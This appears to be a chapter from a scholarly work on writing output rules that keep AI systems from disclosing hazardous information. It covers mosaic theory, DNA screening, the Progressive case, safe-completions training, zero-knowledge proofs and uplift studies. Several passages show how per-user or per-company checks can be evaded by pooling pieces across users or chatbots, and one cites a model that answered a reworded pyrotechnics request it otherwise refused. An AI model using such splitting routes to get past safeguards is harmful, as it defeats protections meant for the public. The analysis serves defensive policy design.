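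The courts faced this in *Taylor v. Department of the Army*. A newspaper reporter asked for the Army's ratings, in four areas, of all 168 of its major combat units. An Army regulation described the ratings of a single unit as unclassified, and a district court ordered the Army to release them all, pointing out that different people could ask for the ratings one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt early. An appeals court reversed the order, and the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1982) summarised the result as allowing the government to withhold a sensitive compilation even if its parts were not necessarily classified. By then the Army had also classified the ratings of single units, as the chapter recommends.

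The order of the pieces can also be information. In another case, from 1978, a court let the National Security Council withhold a chronological list of its memoranda, including the unclassified titles, but left open the possibility of a request for those titles in scrambled order. Similarly, a burglar who knows that the digits of the safe's code are 1, 3 and 7, but not their order, has six possible codes to choose from. Learning the order raises his chance of choosing the right one from 1 in 6 to certainty.

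The mosaic argument has no natural stopping point. The chapter cites a puzzle about 500 missile silos, in which the location of one is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. Officials then have to decide whether a list of 23, 498 or 499 locations is secret. The argument can also apply to information with no obvious bearing on national security. The Nation's *Letter From Newark* describes how the Justice Department defended closed hearings in the case of a man who had worked in the refrigerated-snack business in New Jersey.

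In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a policy that automatically closed certain deportation hearings. The ACLU of Michigan, which welcomed the decision, reported that the court wanted officials to justify secrecy case by case. In its *Statement of Barbara Comstock, Director of Public Affairs* (2002), the Department of Justice stressed that the court had accepted the government's interest in closing hearings that could help terrorists avoid detection. The department disagreed that its guidelines were too broad.

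Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, separates the theory's claim about the world from how people use it. It is uncontroversial that minor facts can become significant in combination, but officials usually use the theory to argue for something, such as withholding a document. According to a Defense Media Network interview with Davis, a scholar of government secrecy, his central complaint is that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify almost any refusal to disclose.

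Jaffer's distinction seems right, and it applies equally to a rule for an AI system. Shamir proves that a harmless-looking piece can complete a dangerous whole, but not that any given piece will. If that possibility alone justified a refusal, the rule would forbid as much as the worst-recipient rule did, including bus timetables. To use the argument responsibly, a developer has to say three things that are not in the text of the piece: which secret the pieces would reveal, which pieces the recipient probably has already, and how much closer this one would bring him to the secret.

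### Judging whole histories

A system that keeps records could evaluate each new answer together with all its earlier ones. After giving a visitor two digits of the code, it would withhold the third. With a threshold of 0.05, it would stop after one digit. If the developer treats everything the system has ever printed as one long run, the ban on giving out all three digits becomes an ordinary trace property, which a program can enforce while the system runs.

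It is difficult to decide whose history to keep. If each user has a separate history, three friends can ask for one digit each and combine them to get the code, while each history shows an increase of only 0.009. The district court in the Taylor case considered the same manoeuvre. The Army could plausibly claim that it would notice a run of requests for 168 ratings, but detecting such a pattern is much harder for a public chatbot with millions of users, some of whom have several accounts.

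The developer can avoid this by treating all users as a single recipient. With the threshold at 0.05, the system may then reveal one digit in total. It can repeat that digit to anyone, since the single recipient already has it, but it has to refuse to reveal the other two to anyone for as long as the code stays the same. The first person to ask therefore determines what everyone else can learn. This is tolerable for a safe, but with general knowledge, answering a chemistry student's question could mean that the system would later have to refuse a different and equally innocent question, because somebody might combine the answers.

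Even a perfect record covers only one company. If three companies each run a chatbot that gives out a different digit of the safe's code, no company's log shows an increase of more than 0.009 in the chance of guessing the code. The companies could pool their logs, but the combined log would contain the whole code. They could instead record only which position each had given out, which works because a code has three numbered positions. For most subjects, nobody has a list of the pieces in advance, and the companies would have to recognise that an answer about sprinklers and an answer about bolts can be combined.

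Verifying each chatbot more strictly would not solve this problem. Suppose two companies each hold one of the two shares, 817 and 308. Before the owner picks her random step, each share is equally likely to be any number on the clock, whatever the code is. Each company's output is therefore statistically independent of the code, so each chatbot passes even the strictest comparison of runs. Yet a user who consults both learns that the code is 317.

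Clarkson and Schneider observe that one can state a rule for several systems by treating them as a single system. This solves the problem of the two companies in theory, but to apply such a rule, each developer would need a model of every other source its users might consult, including competitors' chatbots and the public library.

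## What rules written on outputs can guarantee

Nobody can model every source that a system's users might consult. But many of the difficulties so far arise from requiring a rule to separate hazardous answers from harmless ones exactly, which a useful rule may not need to do. A rule protects people if everything it permits is safe enough, even if it also blocks many harmless answers.

### Safe enough without being exact

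An answer is safe enough here if its expected harm is at or below the developer's threshold for every recipient the system might serve, including those who have collected all its earlier answers. An output rule is sufficient for safety if every answer it permits is safe enough, and necessary if it permits every answer that is safe enough. A sufficient rule therefore never permits a hazardous answer (a false acceptance), and a necessary rule never blocks a harmless one (a false refusal). When recipients differ too much for any output rule to avoid both mistakes, a sufficient rule may still exist.

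Suppose the safe is in a shop with an automated phone line. The safe's code is 317, which the owner took from the number of her bus. The table compares three rules for what the phone line may tell callers.

| Rule | "The last digit is 7" | "The code is the owner's bus number" | "We open at nine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the number 317 | False acceptance | False acceptance | Permitted |
| Block all digits and number words | Blocked | False acceptance | False refusal |
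| Play only three approved recordings, one of them the opening time | Blocked | Blocked | Permitted |

The list of recordings is the only rule here with no false acceptances, but it falsely refuses every caller who asks an innocent question that the recordings don't answer. A rule that the line never play anything would also meet the definition of a sufficient rule, so the case for such rules depends on how much useful output they allow.

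Even with the list, the software that chooses the recording must have no access to the code. Otherwise, a badly designed line could choose its recording according to the code, and someone who knew the scheme could learn the code from harmless sentences. A single call can at most triple anyone's chance of guessing the code, because there are only three recordings, but a series of calls could reveal all the digits.

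Engineers often err on the side of caution. A lift designer, for example, can treat the doors as open whenever they are not fully shut. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for the same caution in a world model, which should "over-approximate" the system's effects where feasible, including everything that might happen and possibly some things that can't. If none of the included effects is harmful, none of the actual effects will be.

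A great attraction of output rules is that nobody has to understand the model that writes the answers. Dalrymple and colleagues want every output to get a verifier's approval before it can affect the world. For a rule on text, a developer can put a small checking program between the model and its users, and then prove

G(delivered ⇒ approved)

The proof has to cover the checker and its connections, but not the model behind it. This helps because verifying the model itself may be infeasible. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on the limits of fixed rules for AI, cites results by Yao that verifying a system's alignment against a fixed specification is computationally intractable. Checking outputs is a smaller task because each check covers only one answer.

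### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order offer the most favourable case for an output rule. A customer sends a sequence written in four letters, and a screening program can compare it with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins before the company builds the molecule. This case is favourable because the program can check the whole output, governments already keep lists of the organisms they regulate, and what a molecule does in a cell does not depend on what the customer believes. Customers differ in skill and intentions, but the possible damage is so great that it can be right to refuse anyone who lacks a good reason to order, as with the £100 million safe.

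In the United States, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) encouraged providers to adopt comprehensive, scalable and verifiable screening. It defines a "sequence of concern" using lists of regulated organisms and toxins. A sequence counts if its best match is a sequence from a listed organism or toxin, unless the same sequence also occurs in an unlisted one. Without this exception, screening would block a great deal of routine research, because related organisms share many genes for ordinary cell functions.

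This rule has a definite answer for every order, given the lists, the databases and a standard for what counts as a match. But a list of organisms leaves out harmful sequences from other sources. According to the Center for Health Security's FAQ on the framework, providers were also to try to screen for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if no regulated organism contains them. Under the framework, the definition itself would expand to include these sequences on 13 October 2026. Makers of benchtop machines, which let a laboratory produce its own DNA, were to build in equivalent screening.

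The word "known" still limits the rule to what biologists already know. A program has to predict the function of an unstudied sequence, for example from its resemblance to sequences whose function is known. Because the prediction is uncertain, someone has to choose a cut-off. A lower cut-off means fewer false acceptances but more false refusals. To prove that no false acceptances remain, she would need to know how the program errs on sequences that nobody has tested.

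Dalrymple and colleagues include DNA screening among the problems they hope formal methods can solve. Their specification asks a system to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to identify and accept those that could benefit human health. Many sequences fit both descriptions, because vaccine developers often work with genes from the pathogen they want to protect against. No system can both reject and accept the same order. Dalrymple and colleagues go on to describe a more modest system, which verifies whether the risk of harmful applications stays below "a conservatively specified bound". Meeting that bound is sufficient but not necessary for safety, so the system will wrongly refuse some vaccine developers' orders.

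The world model in this example covers only how molecular structures relate to disease. Because it leaves out customers, it is far easier to imagine building than a model of everyone who might read a chatbot's answers. But to stay conservative without modeling customers, the bound has to assume the worst recipient, a customer who is both hostile and competent.

Researchers have reported that screening programs missed some sequences they should have flagged, and the programs' makers have issued updates that catch most of them. Anyone who relies on a list has to expect more such updates as biology advances.

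The rule itself is more settled than who has to apply it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American policy from voluntary guidance in 2010, through industry standards and revised guidance in 2023, to requirements attached to research funding. Under the 2024 framework, laboratories with federal money for life sciences research had to buy from providers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 then required agencies to revise or replace the framework. In September 2026 the health department's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still carried a notice that it would be updated once the new framework was available, so it is unclear whether the wider definition will take effect this month.

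Funding conditions, even when in force, don't apply to customers who receive no federal money. ARI, an American advocacy group, therefore asked the government in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) to seek clearer authority from Congress. An open letter signed by life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials, which GEN reported in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), called for mandatory screening. A provider can prove that its program flags every listed sequence, and can separately check who its customers are, but neither safeguard protects anyone from a provider that doesn't screen.

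### Restricted data and the Progressive case

Lawmakers have also tried to define dangerous information by its content. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified. Read literally, this covers the statement that some power stations use plutonium, unless officials have declassified it. Like the phone line's rule, this is a conservative rule that blocks a whole subject and then lists exceptions.

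In *'Born Classified'*, a column in the New York Law Journal, Goodale (1979) described the theory that the government built on this definition. Under this theory, the government had to show only that the information met the definition and that the publisher had the knowledge required by the statute, not that anyone had classified the information or that it had leaked from an official source. Even this law does not punish a disclosure for its content alone, because it forbids people to disclose restricted data "with reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage.

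In February 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials concluded that a significant part of the article was restricted data. Morland maintained that he had used only unclassified sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical parts.

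Comparing the article's content with the definition did not settle the matter, so Warren also considered who could use the article and what was already public. He thought it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building such a weapon takes a large industry and a group of resourceful scientists, but that it might help "a medium size nation" to develop one faster. He found that the article contained concepts he could not find elsewhere. He also noted that collecting public facts took skill, because the author had to recognise which ones were relevant.

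Warren acknowledged that he might be wrong, and compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe freedom of the press. Wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", and nobody could correct that mistake afterwards. He called this a disparity of risk. This disparity is the usual argument for accepting false refusals, and the argument is strong for weapons of this kind, provided that a refusal keeps the information from people who would misuse it.

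That condition soon came into doubt when the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports containing the same concepts and put them on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. In his June 1979 opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read the reports, but he ruled that the mistake had not put them in the public domain. He also dismissed as speculative several newspaper and magazine articles that touched on the same concepts. He quoted an earlier court's observation that readers trust an official in a position to know over a reporter who is guessing. The same sentence can therefore reveal more when an official publishes it, but a rule based on content would treat it the same way whoever published it.

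*United States v. Progressive Inc*, an article in MTSU's encyclopedia, describes how the case ended. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a letter identifying published sources for the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen that also revealed the secret. The government then abandoned its efforts, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and The Progressive published the article in November 1979.

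In this case, a trial judge enforced a definition of dangerous information against a magazine and found the definition neither vague nor too broad as applied to the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the definition was constitutional, so the case did not settle that question. It also did not show whether the article was hazardous. It is disputed whether any country has developed a hydrogen bomb since, and even a clear answer would not show how much the article contributed. In designing output rules, I would give more weight to how much the judge needed beyond the article's content before he could apply the law.

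### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Developers long trained language models to refuse hazardous requests, which is a rule about inputs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, shows how this can fail. OpenAI's model o3 fully answered one request for details about igniting pyrotechnics but refused a differently worded request for the same details. Yuan and colleagues propose "safe-completions", a form of training that rewards the model according to the safety and helpfulness of its answer.

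The training relies on a written policy for each type of hazard. The model first learns from examples to consult the policy and then to answer in full, to answer only in general terms, or to decline and suggest an alternative. In the next stage it produces answers of its own, and two other models score them. One score, s, measures how well the answer complies with the policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. The other, h, measures helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful safe alternative. The reward is

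r = h × s

The table applies the formula to four answers with invented scores.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to maximise helpfulness within the policy's constraints, but their formula treats only severe violations as an absolute limit. As a result, the overview with too much detail scores higher than the one that complies. A developer could prevent this by giving every violation a score of zero. But training would then no longer favour mild violations over serious ones, and less severe failures are one of the benefits they report.

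Safe-completions are not a pure output rule, since both scoring models receive the user's request as well as the final answer. The policy also sensibly tells the model to refuse a user who clearly states an intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Elsewhere, the main test for wrongdoing is whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". This allows a broad overview of common car theft methods but not detailed or targeted help. But a scorer given only the request and the answer has to assume a typical user when judging whether the answer would lower the barrier.

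OpenAI tested the method in two ways, using about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on sensitive topics. One was a controlled comparison of two models with the same architecture and similar training apart from the safety method. The safe-completion model was safer on "dual-use" prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe on other prompts overall. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a scale from 1 to 4.

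The other comparison was between GPT-5 Thinking, trained with safe-completions, and o3, trained to refuse. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the controlled comparison, with its smaller safety gains, is a better guide to what safe-completions achieve.

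A language model did most of the grading, but human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. They judged 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and more often found GPT-5 more helpful. The prompts concerned illegal behaviour, so these rates don't measure safety in ordinary conversations, and some answers the reviewers judged unsafe may have complied with the policy. These tests give a developer reason to prefer the method, but they don't prove that any answer is safe.

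Some more recent work by other researchers keeps the refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method meant to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests a model refuses.

### Young's impossibility argument

Perhaps any attempt to write down what counts as harm must fail. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that complete specification is impossible, however many rules or data a developer adds. The central claim is an inequality from information theory:

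I(O; R) < H(O)

H here stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and not for harm as before. O is the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and R is the specification, which Young also calls I. The inequality is easiest to understand by picking one answer at random, with O as the truth about it and R as the rule's verdict. If half of all answers are harmful, H(O) is one bit. I(O; R), the mutual information, is the amount of this uncertainty that the verdict removes:

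I(O; R) = H(O) − H(O | R)

where H(O | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the verdict is known. The two sides of Young's inequality would be equal if nothing remained. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that the verdict always leaves some doubt.

In the January 2025 version, Young sketches a proof. He argues that harm is external to the specification and so contains information the specification lacks, which contradicts the idea of a perfect specification that determines harm completely. If "external" means that the specification lacks some of the information, the proof assumes its conclusion. If it means only that harm happens outside the system, the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, the lock is external to a note in the owner's drawer, but the note can still record all three digits of the lock's code. Young also compares specifications to maps, which cannot contain everything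 about a territory. But a map can still record without error which towns are on the coast, and O is the same kind of yes-or-no classification.

Young also argues from the ambiguity of the word "harm". Some people count emotional distress as harm and others count only physical injury. Young measures this spread of meanings by its entropy, H(O), which is zero if everyone means the same thing, and conjectures that whenever H(O) is above zero, no formal system can guarantee alignment with the truth about harm. To support this, Young infers that if H(O) is above zero, the specification captures less than H(O). That inference is invalid, because a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a written record of the result captures the whole bit.

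Disagreement about meaning is still an obstacle. If reviewers are split over whether an answer is harmful, no verdict can match them all. A developer can specify one meaning, such as a financial loss above £1,000. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define harm more generally. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) calls existing attempts to explain harm "a mess", but it points out that regulators need a careful definition, since the European Union's proposed AI act referred to harm or harmful effects more than 25 times. Dalrymple and colleagues cite causal definitions as evidence that a formal account is possible, though they concede that it isn't easy. Young would reply that any such definition leaves something out. That seems likely for harm in general, but it is a judgement about a difficult concept, not a result of information theory.

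Even if the theorem is true, it would rule out only a complete specification, one that matches harm in every case, and a sufficient rule doesn't have to do that. Young proposes measuring safety by the ratio I(O; R) / H(O), where lower values indicate more dangerous systems. The table gives this ratio for four rules, assuming that half of all possible answers are harmful.

| Rule | Harmful answers permitted | Harmless answers refused | Young's ratio |
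|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Permit half of the harmless answers and nothing else | 0% | 50% | 0.31 |
| Misjudge 5% of each kind | 5% | 5% | 0.71 |
| Permit all the harmful answers and nothing else | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Mutual information is lowest for the two rules that permit nothing harmful. The worst possible rule gets a perfect score, because reversing its verdicts shows exactly which answers are harmful. Mutual information cannot measure whether a rule is sufficient, because it treats false refusals and false acceptances alike and does not depend on which verdict means "permit".

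Young recommends systems that operate safely despite incomplete specifications, rather than concluding that safety is impossible. The paper acknowledges that doctors make life-and-death decisions without a complete definition of harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could cause catastrophes, states that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe, because whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. The phone line's list of recordings omits almost everything about harm without leaving callers worse off. *The Specification Trap* also denies that specifications are useless, and attributes the problem to specifications that stay fixed while circumstances change.

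### What a proof of compliance covers

Suppose an engineer examines the phone line's software and proves that it will only ever play its three approved recordings. Callers' safety also depends on whether each recording is safe enough, which the proof doesn't cover. To judge that, she has to know about the shop, the safe and the callers.

The evidence that a rule permits only safe outputs varies a great deal. A DNA provider can draw on what biologists know about each listed organism, although this doesn't show that everything off the list is harmless. An official who declassifies a nuclear document judges what it would reveal at the time. For a chatbot that answers general questions, nobody has a list of permitted answers that is both long enough to be useful and demonstrably safe. A developer could still prove that every answer had passed some filter, but the proof would be correct even if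 the filter let harmful answers through.

The claim about safety can also become false while the proof remains valid. Suppose the approved recording gives the opening time as 9.30, and the owner, who likes to take her codes from everyday numbers, resets the safe to 930. The software has not changed, and every call still complies with the list. But a burglar who knows her habit now has a good chance of opening the safe after one phone call.

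Dalrymple and colleagues suggest precautions against assumptions becoming outdated. Operators can watch for signs that the world model is wrong and switch the system off if they appear, or deploy it for a limited period and require fresh verification before it continues. A published specification also lets outsiders challenge its assumptions, though publishing a precise list of hazards is dangerous. For the phone line, running the old proof again would not reveal the problem, because the code was never part of the proof. The reviewer of the recordings has to ask the owner for the current code.

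## Comparing a disclosure with what is already available

A developer could try to avoid defining harm by giving recipients only information they could get anyway. If the code of the safe is already on a noticeboard outside the shop, a phone line that repeats it seems to make no difference. This rule needs no list of hazards, but it does need a precise account of what a recipient could get anyway, which cryptographers have had since the 1980s.

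### Proofs that reveal nothing further

Suppose the owner wants to convince an insurer that she can open the safe, without telling him the code. The safe has a slot in its door. The insurer writes a random word on a card, pushes it through the slot and leaves the room. She opens the safe, reads the card and locks the safe again. When he comes back, she tells him the word. This convinces him, because she could hardly have guessed it. But he has heard only a word he chose himself, so he could have written out the whole conversation without her.

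*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines this idea formally. An exchange is zero-knowledge if the recipient, knowing only that the statement being proved is true, could have independently produced a record that looks just like the real one. Cryptographers call the program that produces the imitation a simulator. They also call the recipient the "verifier", but here that word keeps its earlier meaning.

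One of their examples concerns square numbers on a clock, this time with 77 hours, so 10 × 10 = 100 counts as 23. A prover wants to show that 23 is a square on this clock without revealing that 10 is a square root of it. Each round has three steps.

1. The prover picks a random number, say 5, and sends its square, 25.
2. The recipient tosses a coin and asks for a root either of 25 or of 25 × 23, which is 36 on this clock.
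3. She sends 5 in the first case and 5 × 10 = 50 in the second. He squares her answer to check it.

If 23 were not a square, 25 and 36 could not both be squares, so a cheating prover would fail at least one of the two questions. She would pass each round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 rounds with probability less than one in a million. An honest prover must never answer both questions about the same number, because dividing 50 by 5 reveals the 10.

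The simulator does not know the 10, so it works backwards.

1. It guesses which question the recipient will ask. Suppose it guesses the one about the product.
2. It picks the answer first, say 4, whose square is 16.
3. It calculates the opening number that fits this answer. Here that is 71, because 71 × 23 counts as 16.
4. It shows 71 to the recipient's program and sees which question comes back. If the guess was right, it keeps the round. Otherwise it throws the round away and starts again.

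The opening number is a random square whichever question the simulator guesses, so the recipient's choice cannot depend on the guess, and the simulator succeeds about half the time. The record it keeps (71, the product, 4) passes the check and is exactly as likely as any real round. A recording of the real exchange would therefore convince nobody else. The recipient was convinced because the prover committed to a number before she heard his question, but the finished text does not show the order in which someone produced the numbers.

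The definition also covers recipients who cheat. In a preliminary example by Goldwasser and colleagues, the recipient makes each number by one of two methods, and the prover tells him which method he used. An honest recipient already knows this. A cheat could send an arbitrary number, such as 42, without knowing which method would produce it, and the prover's answer might then tell him something he could not have worked out. The repaired version makes the recipient first show that he knows how he made his numbers.

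Recipients may know things before the exchange starts, so Goldwasser and colleagues give the recipient an extra input that can hold any such knowledge, including records of earlier exchanges. The simulator gets the same input and must succeed whatever it contains. A developer who proved this would not have to find out what each recipient knows. A system that gives out the second of Shamir's shares would fail this test, because someone who already holds 817 could not have produced 308 alone.

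### Why the definition limits computing power

On a clock with 77 hours, the recipient can find the root, 10, himself by trying every number. If the number of hours has several hundred digits, nobody knows a fast way to find the root without that number's prime factors, even though what the recipient already knows determines the answer. If the definition gave him unlimited time, the prover could send him the root and this would count as revealing nothing, since he could have found it eventually. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier theories of knowledge, in which people know every logical consequence of what they know.

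They therefore restrict the recipient and the simulator to polynomial time, meaning that the work may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. Trying every number on the clock exceeds this limit, because each extra digit multiplies the work by ten. By this standard, a calculator that gives a burglar the 66th prime number reveals nothing, because he could have found 317 with a pencil. But a machine that gives him the prime factors of a 600-digit number may reveal a great deal, even though it gives him zero bits of information because the number already determines its factors.

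Computing power also affects how good the imitation has to be. Suppose a judge must decide whether a record is real or simulated. In the strictest version of zero knowledge, real and simulated records have identical probabilities, as with the squares, so even a judge with unlimited time can only guess. In the weakest version, the simulation only has to fool a judge with limited time. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson show in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that if secure encryption exists, every statement with a proof that a computer can check quickly also has a zero-knowledge proof of this weakest kind. A recipient with enough computing power to break the encryption might learn more, so the guarantee depends on what recipients can compute.

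Polynomial time is too generous a limit for a chatbot. It can include a search that would take a burglar ten years by hand, so an answer that saves him those years could count as revealing nothing. The definition is also too strict, because it lets an exchange convey only that one statement, fixed in advance, is true, while people ask a chatbot for things they can't work out alone. Much of what they ask for, such as the melting point of an alloy, can't be calculated from what they already know and has to be looked up. The simulator would therefore need a library and an internet connection, and what it could find there is no longer a mathematical question.

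### Uplift over a baseline

In practice, developers compare two groups of people. One group has the baseline, usually the internet, and the other has the baseline and the AI system. The uplift is

U = P(success with baseline and system) − P(success with baseline)

or, in some studies, the ratio of the two probabilities. This replaces "could have got anyway" with "would have achieved anyway", which is closer to what matters for harm. But it describes a particular kind of recipient doing a particular task, whereas a zero-knowledge proof covers every recipient.

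Developers' safety frameworks use the same comparison to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their wording differs on who the recipient is and what that person would otherwise have.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create known threats. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The framework also tracks a category of risk only if it is "net new", meaning that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the same outcome without advanced AI. In 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level, and Fortune (2025) reported the company's concern about "novice uplift". By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as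 High in this category, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, words its thresholds differently. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but it names no baseline for this threshold. Another threshold, for novel weapons, depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

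| Threshold | Recipient | What he would have otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novice with a basic relevant background | The tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic, known types of weapon | Person or group with a basic technical background | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

None of these thresholds defines how much help counts as "meaningful" or "significant", so two assessors could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model has crossed one.

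### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A randomized trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one that ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and each could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They were given five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

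The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had first received four hours of training in using language models, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

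The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The difference means very little because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

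Other measures favoured the language models. Participants who had them did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with the models also got further through the procedures, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

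Because so few people had completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a reduction in success and more than a doubling, though the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The size of the benefit also depends on the baseline, since multiplying by 1.4 adds 4 percentage points to a success rate of 10% but 20 points to a rate of 50%.

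The trial's researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Perhaps video conveys some of the tacit knowledge that Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people can pass on only by working side by side. Nearly everyone still failed the more difficult tasks.

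The results provide no direct evidence about experts, since the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Experts might gain more, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Novices often could not, and the models frequently gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. The results also do not put an upper limit on how much newer models could help. Most of the trial ran on systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, which are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

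The trial's setting also made the task easier than it would be in real life in some ways and harder in others. A real novice would have to find a laboratory and buy materials, and the public versions of the models would refuse some requests. But he could also study at home and take longer than eight weeks. The trial measured the effect of having the system without identifying which answers helped, so a developer can't use it to decide which answers to forbid.

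### Public facts that nobody has noticed

The participants also knew from the start what they were supposed to make. Someone who wants to do harm first has to choose a method, and a system can help him choose just by pointing to a public fact. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard.

Suppose a newspaper's public archive contains 500 photographs of the shop, and one of them shows the code on a note behind the counter. A burglar who has time to examine 20 of them has a 4% chance of finding it. If a chatbot describes the right photograph, he no longer needs to search. A program that only checks whether the chatbot's answer appears in a public source would approve the answer, since the photograph is public and the description is accurate. But the chatbot also picked that photograph out of the 500, which the program doesn't take into account.

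One can repair the rule by comparing the answer with what the burglar would have found in the time he had. The uplift for this burglar is then 96 percentage points, and the rule blocks the answer. But the repair requires an estimate of how long he would have searched and where. It also makes the verdict depend on who first mentioned the photograph. If he gives the photograph's number and asks for a description, he has already picked it out, and the same answer saves him at most a trip to the archive.

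Drawing attention to information can also prompt someone to attempt a crime, an effect that a trial can't measure if it assigns the task. A visitor who never considered robbing the shop may start to consider it when a chatbot remarks that the code is visible in a photograph. He may be no more likely to succeed if he tries, but he is more likely to try. To measure this, researchers would have to leave people free to choose their own aims, which would be slow and, for serious crimes, unethical.

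Defensive work has the same problem. Bostrom argues that the better people focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. A consultant who lists the shop's three weakest points, even using only public photographs, saves a burglar the work of finding them. Refusing to discuss the subject can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, a book Bostrom calls "rather dull", became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

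Public availability is good evidence that a disclosure adds little only when the recipient already knows what to look for, and the text of the answer seldom shows whether they do.

### Two suppliers of the same fact

Now suppose that two websites each publish the whole code, and that a burglar with one guess can consult either.

| Sites that publish the code | Burglar's chance of opening the safe |
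|---|---|
| Neither | 0.001 |
| The first only | 1 |
| The second only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Because both sites publish the code, removing either one would leave the burglar's chances unchanged. Each site can truthfully claim that it gives burglars nothing they could not get anyway, yet together they have raised his chance by 0.999. This differs from Shamir's shares, where a piece was useless without the other piece, because here each site adds nothing only when the other has also published the code.

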